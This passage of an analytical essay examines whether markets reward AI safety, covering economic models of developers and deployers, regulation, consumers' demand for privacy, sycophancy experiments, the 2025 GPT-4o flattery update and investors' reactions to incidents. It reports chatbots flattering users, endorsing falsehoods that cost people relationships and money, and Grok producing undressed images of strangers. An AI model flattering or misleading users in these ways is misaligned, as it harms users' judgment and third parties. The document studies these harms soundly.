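The most a buyer would pay for one more point of protection for outsiders is *c* divided by *d*, the price rise that would exactly cancel the point's added appeal. Suppose a point of protection adds 0.2 to a model's appeal, and each additional $1,000 a month subtracts 0.5. The buyer would then pay up to $400 a month for the point. If *c* were close to zero and *b* were large, businesses would be paying for their own safety but not for the safety of outsiders.

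People may be more generous in an experiment than with their employer's budget, so researchers would also need records of real purchases. The scores that buyers give to competing bids would be especially useful. They would show whether a supplier that scored best on performance and price ever lost a contract because of safety, and whether buyers reward suppliers for doing more than the minimum. A survey asking managers whether safety is important can't show this, because almost all of them will say it is.

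If regulated businesses buy Claude for its safety, they should stay with it when a competitor's model writes better code, even if software start-ups leave. The third quarter of 2026 was a rough test of this, because OpenAI had a strong new model and customers were unhappy with some of Anthropic's. Anthropic's growth slowed, which suggests that quality matters a great deal, but its quarterly revenue still rose by 45%. The total doesn't show which customers stayed or why, and the dispute over keeping customers' data makes the result harder to interpret.

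The best test of what customers prefer would compare two versions of the same model that differ only in their safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came close to this, but Anthropic decided which organisations could have Mythos, so their sales are weak evidence of customers' preferences. A developer could learn more by offering businesses an optional safeguard that protected only outsiders and varying its price at random. Researchers could also check how many businesses using Musk's AI models for coding or office work cancelled in January 2026, when Grok was generating images on X that undressed strangers. The scandal did not make the models worse at that work, so more cancellations than usual that month would be good evidence that some businesses care about more than their own protection.

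## How far business customers' losses move the model developer

When a chatbot misleads someone, the deployer usually loses money first, as Air Canada did. The developer shares the loss only if its customers can pass some of it back, for instance by paying less for a model that causes more accidents. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much pressure this would put on the developer if every company cared only about profit.

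Tsoy's model has one developer and several competing deployers. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot does this loses reputation or pays a penalty. The developer has no liability and no reputation at stake, so it gains from safety only if safety raises the fee it can charge. The companies act in this order:

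1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety work to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

At each stage the companies know what has happened so far and foresee how the others will respond.

### What a deployer spends

Investing in safety here means buying training examples that make the model less likely to cause an accident. Each deployer buys this many units of safety data, or none if the result is negative:

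*k* = (*β* × *b* × *A* ÷ *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)) − *n*^*ρ*

The first term is the total amount of safety the deployer wants, and the second is what it already gets from the developer. The symbols are:

- *k*: the units of data the deployer buys.
- *b*: the accident cost on each sale that more data could remove, measured at the model's original level of safety.
- *β*: the learning exponent, which sets how fast accidents fall as data grows. If it is 1, twice the data means half the accidents.
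- *A*: the profit a deployer loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit.
- *λ*: the price the deployer pays for a unit of data.
- *n*: the developer's units of data, counting the model's original safety as 1.
- *ρ*: the transfer exponent, between 0 and 1, which sets how useful the developer's general data is for the deployer's particular business.

As an invented example, suppose that accidents would cost a deployer $4 million in profit at the model's original level of safety (*b* × *A*), that a unit of data costs it $10,000, and that *β* is 1. The deployer wants 20 units, which is the square root of 400 (4,000,000 / 10,000). At 20 units it still loses $200,000 to accidents, but a 21st unit would cost $10,000 and save only about $9,500. If the developer's work is already worth 5 units to the deployer, the deployer buys the other 15.

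Tsoy finds that deployers generally invest more than would maximise the joint profit of the whole industry, including the developer. With *m* deployers and substitutability *γ* (0 for unrelated products, 1 for identical ones), a deployer's own profit is (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) ÷ (2 − *γ*) times as sensitive to its costs as the industry's joint profit is. With five deployers and a substitutability of 0.8, this ratio is 4.4 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.7. When *β* is 1, investment grows with the square root of this sensitivity, so each deployer wants about 1.9 times as much safety as would be most profitable for the industry, which in the example is 20 units instead of about 10.

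The extra spending is a way to take business from rivals. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more trips, and about 73 cents of every extra dollar it earns this way comes out of its rivals' profits. When all five agencies spend more, these gains cancel out, but each still pays for the data.

Safety spending that is too high to maximize an industry's profit isn't necessarily too high for everyone else. Tsoy's broader measure, *market welfare*, also counts what consumers gain from buying the products, and by that measure the five deployers overshoot by only 9%. Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer. If the market stays the same size, each deployer in the example would want 25 units when there are two deployers, 20 when there are five and about 16 when there are ten, because a deployer with fewer sales has less to lose from accidents.

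### Why the developer may spend too little

A safer model saves deployers money, and bargaining over fees determines how much of that saving the developer gets. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, deployers pay a flat subscription on top of running costs, and the developer's own data costs $2,500 a unit. Suppose also that the transfer exponent is 0.5, so 25 units of the developer's data help a deployer as much as 5 units of its own, and 100 units help as much as 10. The developer's data is less useful to any one deployer than that deployer's own data, but it helps all five deployers.

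Once the developer has 25 units, one more would save each deployer about $1,000 on its own data, or $5,000 in total. The developer would get half of this, which only just covers the cost of the extra unit, so it stops at 25. The companies would do best jointly if it continued to 100 units, where one more would save the deployers $2,500 in total. The developer therefore chooses a quarter of the jointly best level. With other numbers, this fraction is the developer's share of bargaining power raised to the power 1/(1 − *ρ*), as long as deployers are also investing and the developer does more than the minimum.

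The developer has already spent money on safety work by the time it bargains with the deployers, so no deployer has to reimburse it in full. The deployers would pay for more safety work if they could all commit to it beforehand, but each negotiates separately.

Charging by the amount of text the model processes makes the shortfall worse. The fee raises the deployer's cost on every sale, and the deployer loses business to rivals, so in the example each dollar of fee reduces the deployer's profit by about $1.41. The developer therefore can't charge as much for safety, and it chooses only about an eighth of the jointly best level.

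Even so, the shortfall doesn't make the products less safe. Each deployer buys 15 units if the developer has 25 and 10 if it has 100, and ends up with the equivalent of 20 either way. The companies do lose money, because with subscription fees they spend a total of $810,000 on data instead of $747,500.

Tsoy's formulas also show that the developer may not respond at all to how much accidents cost its customers. If that cost doubled, the customers would want about 41% more safety, but the developer would add none as long as they were still buying data of their own. They value the developer's safety work because it saves them from buying data, and the price of data wouldn't have changed.

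Accident costs do affect the developer's decision once its safety work has replaced the deployers' work. This can happen when the developer has many customers, since the same work helps all of them. With 14 deployers instead of five, the developer in the example would do all the safety work, and safety would be about 10% below the level that maximises market welfare. It can also happen when deployers cannot fix a fault themselves. If they could do nothing, doubling the cost of accidents would lead the developer to raise safety by about 26%.

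An airline can reduce its chatbot's false promises by having it quote the official fare rules, but it can do much less about a model that conceals its intentions. Customers' losses should therefore put more pressure on the developer to prevent concealment than to prevent false promises, provided that customers notice the concealment. Tsoy assumes that deployers know how much safety work the developer has done before they agree on a fee, so information asymmetry doesn't weaken the developer's incentive in his model.

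### Standards, fines and subsidies

Tsoy also considers what governments could do, assuming that they enforce every rule perfectly. Applied to the example with five deployers and subscription fees, his formulas give these results:

| Policy | Developer's data | Data each deployer buys | Resulting safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Deployers' products must reach 15 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
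| Deployers' products must reach 30 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| The developer must have 100 units | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Fines double deployers' accident costs | 25 | 23 | 28 |
| A subsidy halves deployers' data costs | 6 | 26 | 28 |
| A subsidy halves the developer's data costs | 100 | 10 | 20 |

(Safety is measured in units of a deployer's own data.)

A minimum standard for deployers' products has no effect unless it is stricter than what they would choose anyway. A standard for the developer saves the companies money by moving work to the developer, where it helps everyone, but in the example it makes products safer only if it is set above 400 units, when the deployers no longer buy any data. Subsidising the developer also saves the companies money without improving safety. Tsoy suggests that a government could recover part of the subsidy's cost by taxing the companies.

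Fines and subsidies for deployers improve safety. But a subsidy leads the developer to cut its own safety work by three quarters, because the developer's data now saves deployers less money.

The measures that improve safety also have drawbacks. To reach a standard of 30, each deployer would spend another $100,000 on data but avoid only about $67,000 in accident costs. Fines would also reduce profits, and subsidies would need public money. Tsoy warns that a very strict standard could make deployers give up on AI or drive the developer out of the market.

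A law that moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer changes neither safety nor anyone's profit in an extension of the model where the companies bargain over the deployers' safety work as well as the fee. The developer raises its fee to cover the cost. New liability, for harm that no company previously paid for, normally increases safety investment. But if much of the new cost comes from accidents that no amount of data could prevent, the companies sell less and have less reason to invest.

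*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* focuses more on who is liable. It applies Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, in which a company that could reduce a danger but bears none of the loss will tend to do too little. Tsoy's developer avoids some of this problem because deployers pay it for safety. But as *Data Governance* points out, a contract between developer and deployer doesn't compensate the person harmed for any of their loss.

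### How a weak standard can backfire

In Tsoy's model, a standard that is too low has no effect. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that such a standard could make products less safe.

The simplest model has one developer and one deployer, which share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. The developer works on safety first and the deployer adds to it, and each improvement costs more than the last. With an equal revenue split, equal costs and no regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to the product's safety, which reaches 0.50 on the model's scale.

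If the law requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.38, below its current 0.50, the developer can stop its safety work and leave the deployer to meet the standard alone. The developer's share of the revenue falls, but it saves the cost of that work, so its profit rises slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.19. The deployer's profit drops to about 0.05, which is still better than leaving the market. Safety falls by almost a quarter. Without the law, the developer couldn't profit from stopping its safety work, because the deployer would raise safety only to 0.25 and there would be much less revenue to share.

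Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple model some weak standard will always backfire unless one company takes all the revenue. The size of the effect varies. A standard of 0.49, for example, would lower safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

Tsoy attributes the difference between the two results to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before the developer starts work, so the developer can leave more of the work to the deployer and still collect its share. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the developer has done its work, and a deployer facing a larger safety bill will agree only to a lower fee. This is closer to an ordinary purchase of access to a finished AI model. The danger of backfiring is more relevant to a deployer that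 signs a revenue-sharing deal before the developer trains the AI model.

Rules for both companies work much better. If the law required a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, the product's safety level would double and each company's profit would rise from 0.1875 to 0.25. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had done its part, the deployer would earn more by doing less than it had agreed. Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. It would let them enforce an agreement that benefits both, as well as protecting the public.

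### Harm that neither company pays for

Tsoy's finding that deployers invest slightly too much depends heavily on his measure of market welfare, which leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. In an appendix, he adds the harm that companies' fines don't cover. With five deployers and a substitutability of 0.8, his formula implies that deployers invest too little once this uncovered harm to consumers exceeds about 22 cents for every dollar that accidents directly cost a deployer. If consumers lost as much as deployers did, the best level of safety in the example would be about 25 units, not 20.

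These figures assume that more data could prevent all the harm to consumers. If some accidents are unavoidable, safety work can also increase harm, because it lowers deployers' costs, which leads them to sell more, and more sales bring more of these accidents. Tsoy shows that this could even make the best level of safety lower than it would be if harm to consumers didn't count.

Tsoy leaves out third parties, except where a deployer has to pay a penalty for harming them. Including them would have much the same effect as including consumers. Every dollar of preventable harm that no company pays for would raise the level of safety that deployers ought to reach. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic harm. He considers smaller errors that become steadily rarer as developers and deployers add training data, and there is little reason to expect catastrophes to follow that pattern.

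*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic about deployers because it allows that they may bear only a fraction of the damage to society, and a smaller fraction where law enforcement is weak. They then do too little *verification*, which means checking that AI systems do what they should. The paper also assumes that one deployer's checking produces tools and knowledge that others can use, whereas in Tsoy's model a deployer's data helps only itself. Tsoy's assumptions fit a chatbot that promises refunds its owner then has to pay, while the more pessimistic ones fit a recruitment system that rejects good candidates unnoticed.

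### Rival developers and newcomers

Tsoy's main model has only one developer, but he sketches what would happen with several. Deployers could threaten to switch, so fees would fall. He argues that safety investment would stay the same, because a rival's offer changes how much the developer can charge overall but not how much another unit of safety is worth.

This argument seems to leave out the number of customers each developer has. In the main model, the developer invests partly because the same work helps every deployer it serves. With a transfer exponent of 0.5, a developer that lost half its customers to a rival would cut its safety data to about a quarter of the original amount, as long as deployers were still buying safety data of their own. Tsoy also has to assume switching is difficult. If it were easy, developers would undercut each other until none could recover its costs.

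A deployer could instead use a free open-weight model. If that model started with the same basic safety, the deployer in the example would have to buy 19 units of data instead of 15, because it would get no further help from a developer. The product would be equally safe, but the deployer would do nearly all the work.

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Safety versus performance*, consider damage to a developer's own reputation, a pressure that Tsoy leaves out. They compare an established developer with a newcomer. Each divides its training data between examples that improve performance and examples that improve safety. The public and regulators watch the established company more closely, so it has to meet a stricter safety limit, which makes its model somewhat less useful.

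Even if the established company had unlimited data, a newcomer under a looser limit could match its performance with a finite amount. When the established company's data is limited, the newcomer's advantage depends on how much data the company has. If the company has little, the newcomer needs roughly as much. In a middle range, a 16-fold increase in the established company's data raises the amount the newcomer needs only about eightfold, based on a figure estimated from real language models. Beyond that range, extra data for the established company hardly raises the amount the newcomer needs.

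The stricter limit protects the established company's customers but makes it easier for a less careful company to win them. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that this could start a race to the bottom. But they assume that users choose the model with the best performance, that companies can't compete on price and that no deployers come between developers and users. Business customers that reject any supplier below a minimum level of safety would force the newcomer to accept a stricter limit too. In the researchers' model, if the newcomer's looser limit gives it a large performance advantage, halving that advantage means it needs nearly eight times as much data to catch up with an established company that has unlimited data.

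## What consumers choose when safety and appeal conflict

Consumers have no purchasing department to test chatbots for them, and few read system cards. But they do have opinions about how AI companies should treat them. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) tried to put prices on some of these opinions by surveying 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed users' conversations, whether the company trained models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

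Judging by these choices, users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their chats, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their chats out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 a month to avoid human review.

All three features concern the handling of data or advertising. No plan offered more accurate answers, less flattery or better protection against misuse, so the experiment doesn't measure what people would pay for safe behaviour. The largest figure may even count against some safety work, because developers use human reviewers to investigate abuse. A promise that nobody will read the chats would appeal to people planning fraud as well as people discussing a divorce.

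The choices were also hypothetical. Zou, who works for the vendor Profound, treats the amounts as relative values, not market prices. Only 18% of users said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

Trust doesn't seem to decide which assistant people use most. Among the 592 people who ranked both products, 59% trusted Claude more and 41% trusted ChatGPT more. Yet 58% of users had ChatGPT as their main assistant, and only 7% had Claude. Fewer people have tried Claude, but that explains only part of the gap. About a fifth of those who had used Claude in the past month made it their main assistant, compared with two thirds for ChatGPT. For coding, Claude was the main choice of 33% of users, so people seem to pick it for what it does well.

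### Paying for a guarantee

People offered more for privacy in an experiment with real money. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) set up a simulated online shop for 610 people. Participants could let an AI system personalise their basket, which earned them more but might leak their data to an algorithm that would then charge them higher prices. Afterwards they could bid for a label guaranteeing that the next round's system was safe.

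Someone who cared only about money should have bid at most 15 coins, worth 30 cents. People who had used the AI system bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had avoided it bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues conclude that demand for verified privacy is strong. However, bids were about as high in a version of the experiment where the danger was a random surcharge and no data could leak, so people were probably paying in large part for certainty about their earnings.

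The first round provides better evidence of concern about privacy. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the AI system, the same as when they faced a 30% chance of a surcharge. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 56% used it if the risk was a surcharge, 42% if it might leak their answers about personal preferences, and 34% if it might leak their age, gender and income range. A company that can credibly tell people how large a risk is may therefore win customers from one that does not. But no label can yet guarantee that a chatbot will give good advice, and the losses in this experiment were immediate and easy to understand.

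### Experiments on flattery

Sycophancy is a harder test of consumers' preferences because users may like the harmful answer best. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which most readers of an internet forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done.

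People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and rated their own likelihood of returning 13% higher, which are modest differences. In the live conversations, flattery added about half a point to quality ratings and 0.6 points to the likelihood of returning, both on seven-point scales. The flattering chatbot took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models did, so its level of flattery was not unusual.

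After the live conversations about their quarrels, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. The other person may therefore lose an apology, despite having no say in which chatbot the user chooses.

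Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", so some of them may have wanted honest advice and thought they were getting it. That would be information asymmetry, which might need a different remedy from a real taste for flattery. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will fix the problem either way.

Their experiments compared approval only with disapproval, so people might simply have disliked being criticised. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot that presented several points of view. They asked 500 people to talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which they would most like to continue with. Participants chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with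 the one-third expected by chance.

People who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Its advice was less of a reason to choose it. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a flattering chatbot scored higher than a neutral one for emotional support, but they found no clear difference in ratings for practical advice and new perspectives. The other 45% of choices leave a large market for a company that sells a less flattering chatbot.

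### How much flattery is enough

A developer doesn't necessarily gain by adding more flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to create four chatbots. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two flattered the user, mildly or heavily. On standard tests, they behaved very differently:

| Chatbot | Agreed with the user's stated opinion | Gave accurate answers after the user pushed back |
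|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Heavy flattery | 89.5% | 8.7% |

(The opinions come from a set of questions about language research, and the accuracy scores from a test of common misconceptions.)

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss political questions with one of the four chatbots, and another 198 get feedback from one on emails they had written. People found the accurate chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But neither flattering chatbot scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, and the final emails were about equally good. Each study had only about 50 people per chatbot, so it could have missed a small benefit from flattery.

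*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit when people judged replies about work and personal conflicts. Quality ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell as replies became sycophantic. People also usually found very flattering replies less warm, except in disputes between people who were close.

These results suggest that a developer has little to gain from making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, but may lose customers by making it more candid. These incentives protect users poorly if the ordinary chatbot is already too agreeable. The one Naveed and Fain tested was right only 60% of the time after a user challenged it.

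In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which, then named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, though no money changed hands. Two of the models had received extra training on people's ratings of AI answers. Participants said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the one trained to fit their individual tastes than for the original model, and 33 cents more for the one trained on everybody's ratings together.

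The extra training made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, but also more specific. All three qualities were associated with higher ratings, specificity most strongly. By Kirk and colleagues' figures, the increase in sycophancy would explain about one point of a rise of roughly five points on a 100-point scale. If bids followed ratings, sycophancy would be worth about eight cents a week to a customer, which could still matter a great deal to a company with hundreds of millions of users. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers observed these qualities and did not vary them one at a time.

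### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI unintentionally tested a more flattering version of GPT-4o on the public. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several measures of a good answer when it trains its models. For this update, it added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and included more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main measure, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

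For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the *New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers produced many versions of a ChatGPT update, and that one, known inside the company as HH, did best in an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions of a product. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

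The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong with HH, which was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly. But the results of OpenAI's other tests looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI released HH despite its own testers' concerns because, by its own account, the users who had tried it liked it.

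The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Complaints started at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential. Fortune quoted the blogger Tim Urban, who had shown the chatbot some chapters of his manuscript and said he now felt like Mark Twain. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

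The episode gives Belfield a very quick example of an unsafe product failing. OpenAI withdrew a version that had performed well on the company's own metrics, and no court or regulator had to act. It also promised to block future releases over problems such as sycophancy, even when A/B tests looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

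The journalist Kelsey Piper compared the episode to New Coke, a sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985. It had won taste tests, but customers demanded the old recipe back. People may enjoy a sip of something that they wouldn't want to drink every day. If the same thing happened with HH, OpenAI misjudged what its customers wanted by relying on A/B tests, and a better test would have been better for both its profits and its users.

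But Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users, and these users may not have been typical. Someone who tests a chatbot by asking about soggy cereal is in little danger from the answer. The people most at risk believed what ChatGPT told them, so they had less reason to complain. Since March, OpenAI's leaders had been getting emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

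Altman acknowledged that the version OpenAI restored was also too flattering. OpenAI didn't go back further because that version, from late March, was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. Public ridicule had led OpenAI to remove the most blatant flattery, but a milder form stayed in the default product for months.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Not all of these cases can be blamed on one update, and some of the people may have been ill already. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also run a month-long study of 981 people, which found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness can lead to heavy use as well as result from it, but in either case a company that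 measures success by how often people return will count some of its unhappiest users as successes.

### When the safer model seemed cold

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model. It was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford who tested it with Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. Some users told OpenAI that the new model was colder and they felt they had lost a friend.

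That October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" inside the company. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. Customers could soon choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

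This is the clearest evidence that a developer saw a conflict between safe behaviour and popularity. It doesn't show how many customers the company lost because of GPT-5's manner, because rival products were improving too. A friendlier tone also doesn't have to mean worse advice. Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately, and a warm, human style didn't change how strongly the advice affected people's view of their quarrel. A company could therefore try to make a model friendlier without making it more sycophantic, though training on users' ratings tends to increase both. OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement" and that it counts returning users because people come back to useful things.

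### Companions, adult content and fewer refusals

Many people want more than practical help from a chatbot. In Zou's survey, between 28% and 38% of users in each age group used AI for companionship, with no clear trend by age. People form attachments even to assistants not designed as companions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude, including 4,150 that showed moderate or severe attachment. In these conversations, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner. Some kept files of shared memories to preserve their partner between conversations.

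OpenAI faced this demand before ChatGPT existed. Around 2020 it supplied the model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with their companions and exchanged sexual messages with them. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Some OpenAI employees thought the business was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content.

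In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder connects the plan with the company's need for growth, and notes that Altman has often cited *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his operating system, as an inspiration. The earlier ban had turned away business from customers who wanted these conversations. But erotic conversation isn't unsafe in itself, since an adult who enjoys it may harm nobody. The harder problems are emotional dependence, keeping children out, and protecting real people from sexual images of themselves.

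Elon Musk's company has promoted Grok from the start as a chatbot that answers questions others refuse, but this hasn't made it a leading assistant. In Zou's survey, 20% of users had tried Grok in the past month, but only 1.8% used it as their main assistant, and 21% of its users had a paid plan, compared with 32% for ChatGPT. The survey came five months after the scandal over undressed women, which may have put people off, and Grok differs from ChatGPT in many other ways. Even so, general demand for fewer limits should have given Grok a larger share. Demand for particular kinds of forbidden content can still be strong, as the millions of sexualised images showed.

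Excessive refusals annoy far more people, including those who want nothing forbidden. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised that the new models refused unnecessarily less often than its earlier ones. Complaints about refusals, like those over Claude Fable 5's filters, can easily turn into pressure for weaker filters. But they aren't evidence that customers want an unsafe product, because refusing a harmless question protects nobody.

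None of the consumer experiments described here varied refusals of harmful requests separately from refusals of harmless ones, so they can't show whether ordinary users would give up any convenience to stop a chatbot from helping a criminal.

### Second thoughts

Defenders of the market can reply that people want something better than what they choose in the moment. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which respondents named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Someone who gets bad advice from a flattering chatbot may later regret it and switch. In that case, a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to make its chatbot more honest, if it planned far enough ahead.

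A flattering chatbot can keep more subscribers than an honest one in a short test but earn less from each over time. In a hypothetical example, an honest chatbot costs $20 a month and loses 5% of its subscribers each month. A more flattering version at the same price loses 4% a month for the first three months, then 7% a month as disappointed customers leave. After three months, the flattering version has kept 88% of its subscribers and the honest one 86%, so a company that ended the test then would choose the flattering version. But the average subscriber would pay about $310 in total for the flattering version, compared with $400 for the honest one.

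The best evidence so far shows little sign of such disappointment. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Users of the flattering chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and felt increasingly well understood. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Customers are unlikely to blame their chatbot for being slightly less happy with their friends, so they have no reason to cancel.

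Users sometimes regret relying on a chatbot when the harm is easy to see. In *Who's in Charge?*, users tended to approve of conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. But in about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to a partner or relative, and many regretted it at once. Some told the chatbot "It wasn't me". In another group of about 50 cases, people had come to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them went on believing the falsehoods, which made them less likely than the first group to punish the chatbot for its sycophancy.

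The trial lasted only three weeks, however, and participants couldn't switch to another chatbot. In a better test, researchers would give people real subscriptions to more or less flattering versions of the same model for a year, let them switch versions at any time, and record who renewed. Researchers could also ask people to choose a version before they had a problem to discuss, then let them switch in the middle of a quarrel. If many chose candour in advance and abandoned it when upset, a setting that was slow to change might serve them better than one they could change at any moment. OpenAI could learn something from how many customers pick its "candid" personality and how long they keep it.

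The most useful experiment would show some users an independent assessment of their own past conversations, including the mistakes the chatbot had let pass, before they chose again. If they then switched to the more honest version, better information could give companies a reason to compete on honesty. If they stayed with the flattering one, labels and published test scores would do little good. Even an informed choice would reflect only what the user wanted, and not the interests of people who aren't customers, such as a friend who never got an apology.

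## What safety failures cost the companies responsible

In February 2023 Google published an advertisement for Bard, its rival to ChatGPT. The advertisement included an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. On 8 February, as news of the error spread, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

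The fall was large for a hallucination that hurt nobody, perhaps because investors took the error mainly as a sign that Google was falling behind. Microsoft had shown off its own AI search engine the day before, and Google's presentation on the 8th disappointed people who had hoped for a strong reply. Alphabet never had to pay the $100 billion to anyone, and by mid-May its shares cost more than they had before the fall.

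### What investors do

Researchers try to look beyond single episodes like Bard's with *event studies*, which compare a company's share price after an incident with the price they would expect from the rest of the market's movements. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21% after AI incidents at five American banks and financial companies. A loss that large would be devastating, but five companies are far too few to establish what is typical, and one company's collapse for other reasons could account for most of the average.

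Research on hacking gives another reason for caution. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied data from 2012 to 2022 and found that share-price losses after these incidents were no longer statistically significant once they corrected for biases in the usual method.

However, a small fall in the share price doesn't prove that an incident cost the company little. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Tianqi Jiang and colleagues that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Investors who expect some accidents will pay less for the shares from the start, so they learn little new from an accident.

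Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for this kind of advance discount. In their model, a company is worth

value = (*E* − *p* × *L*) ÷ (*r* + *t*)

where *E* is the cash it expects to earn each year if nothing goes wrong, *p* is the yearly chance of an AI incident, *L* is the average loss from one, *r* is the return investors normally require, and *t* is the extra return they want for bearing the risk of a rare, large loss. Using more AI raises *E* but also *p*. Managing social risks badly raises both *p* and *L*.

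Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million a year and investors require a 10% return, so it is worth $1 billion. Investors then decide that it has a 2% chance each year of a $50 million incident, and they raise the return they require to 10.2%. The company's value falls to about $971 million, so its owners lose $29 million before any incident has happened. About $10 million of that reflects the expected loss from incidents, and the other $19 million reflects the extra return investors require for bearing the risk.

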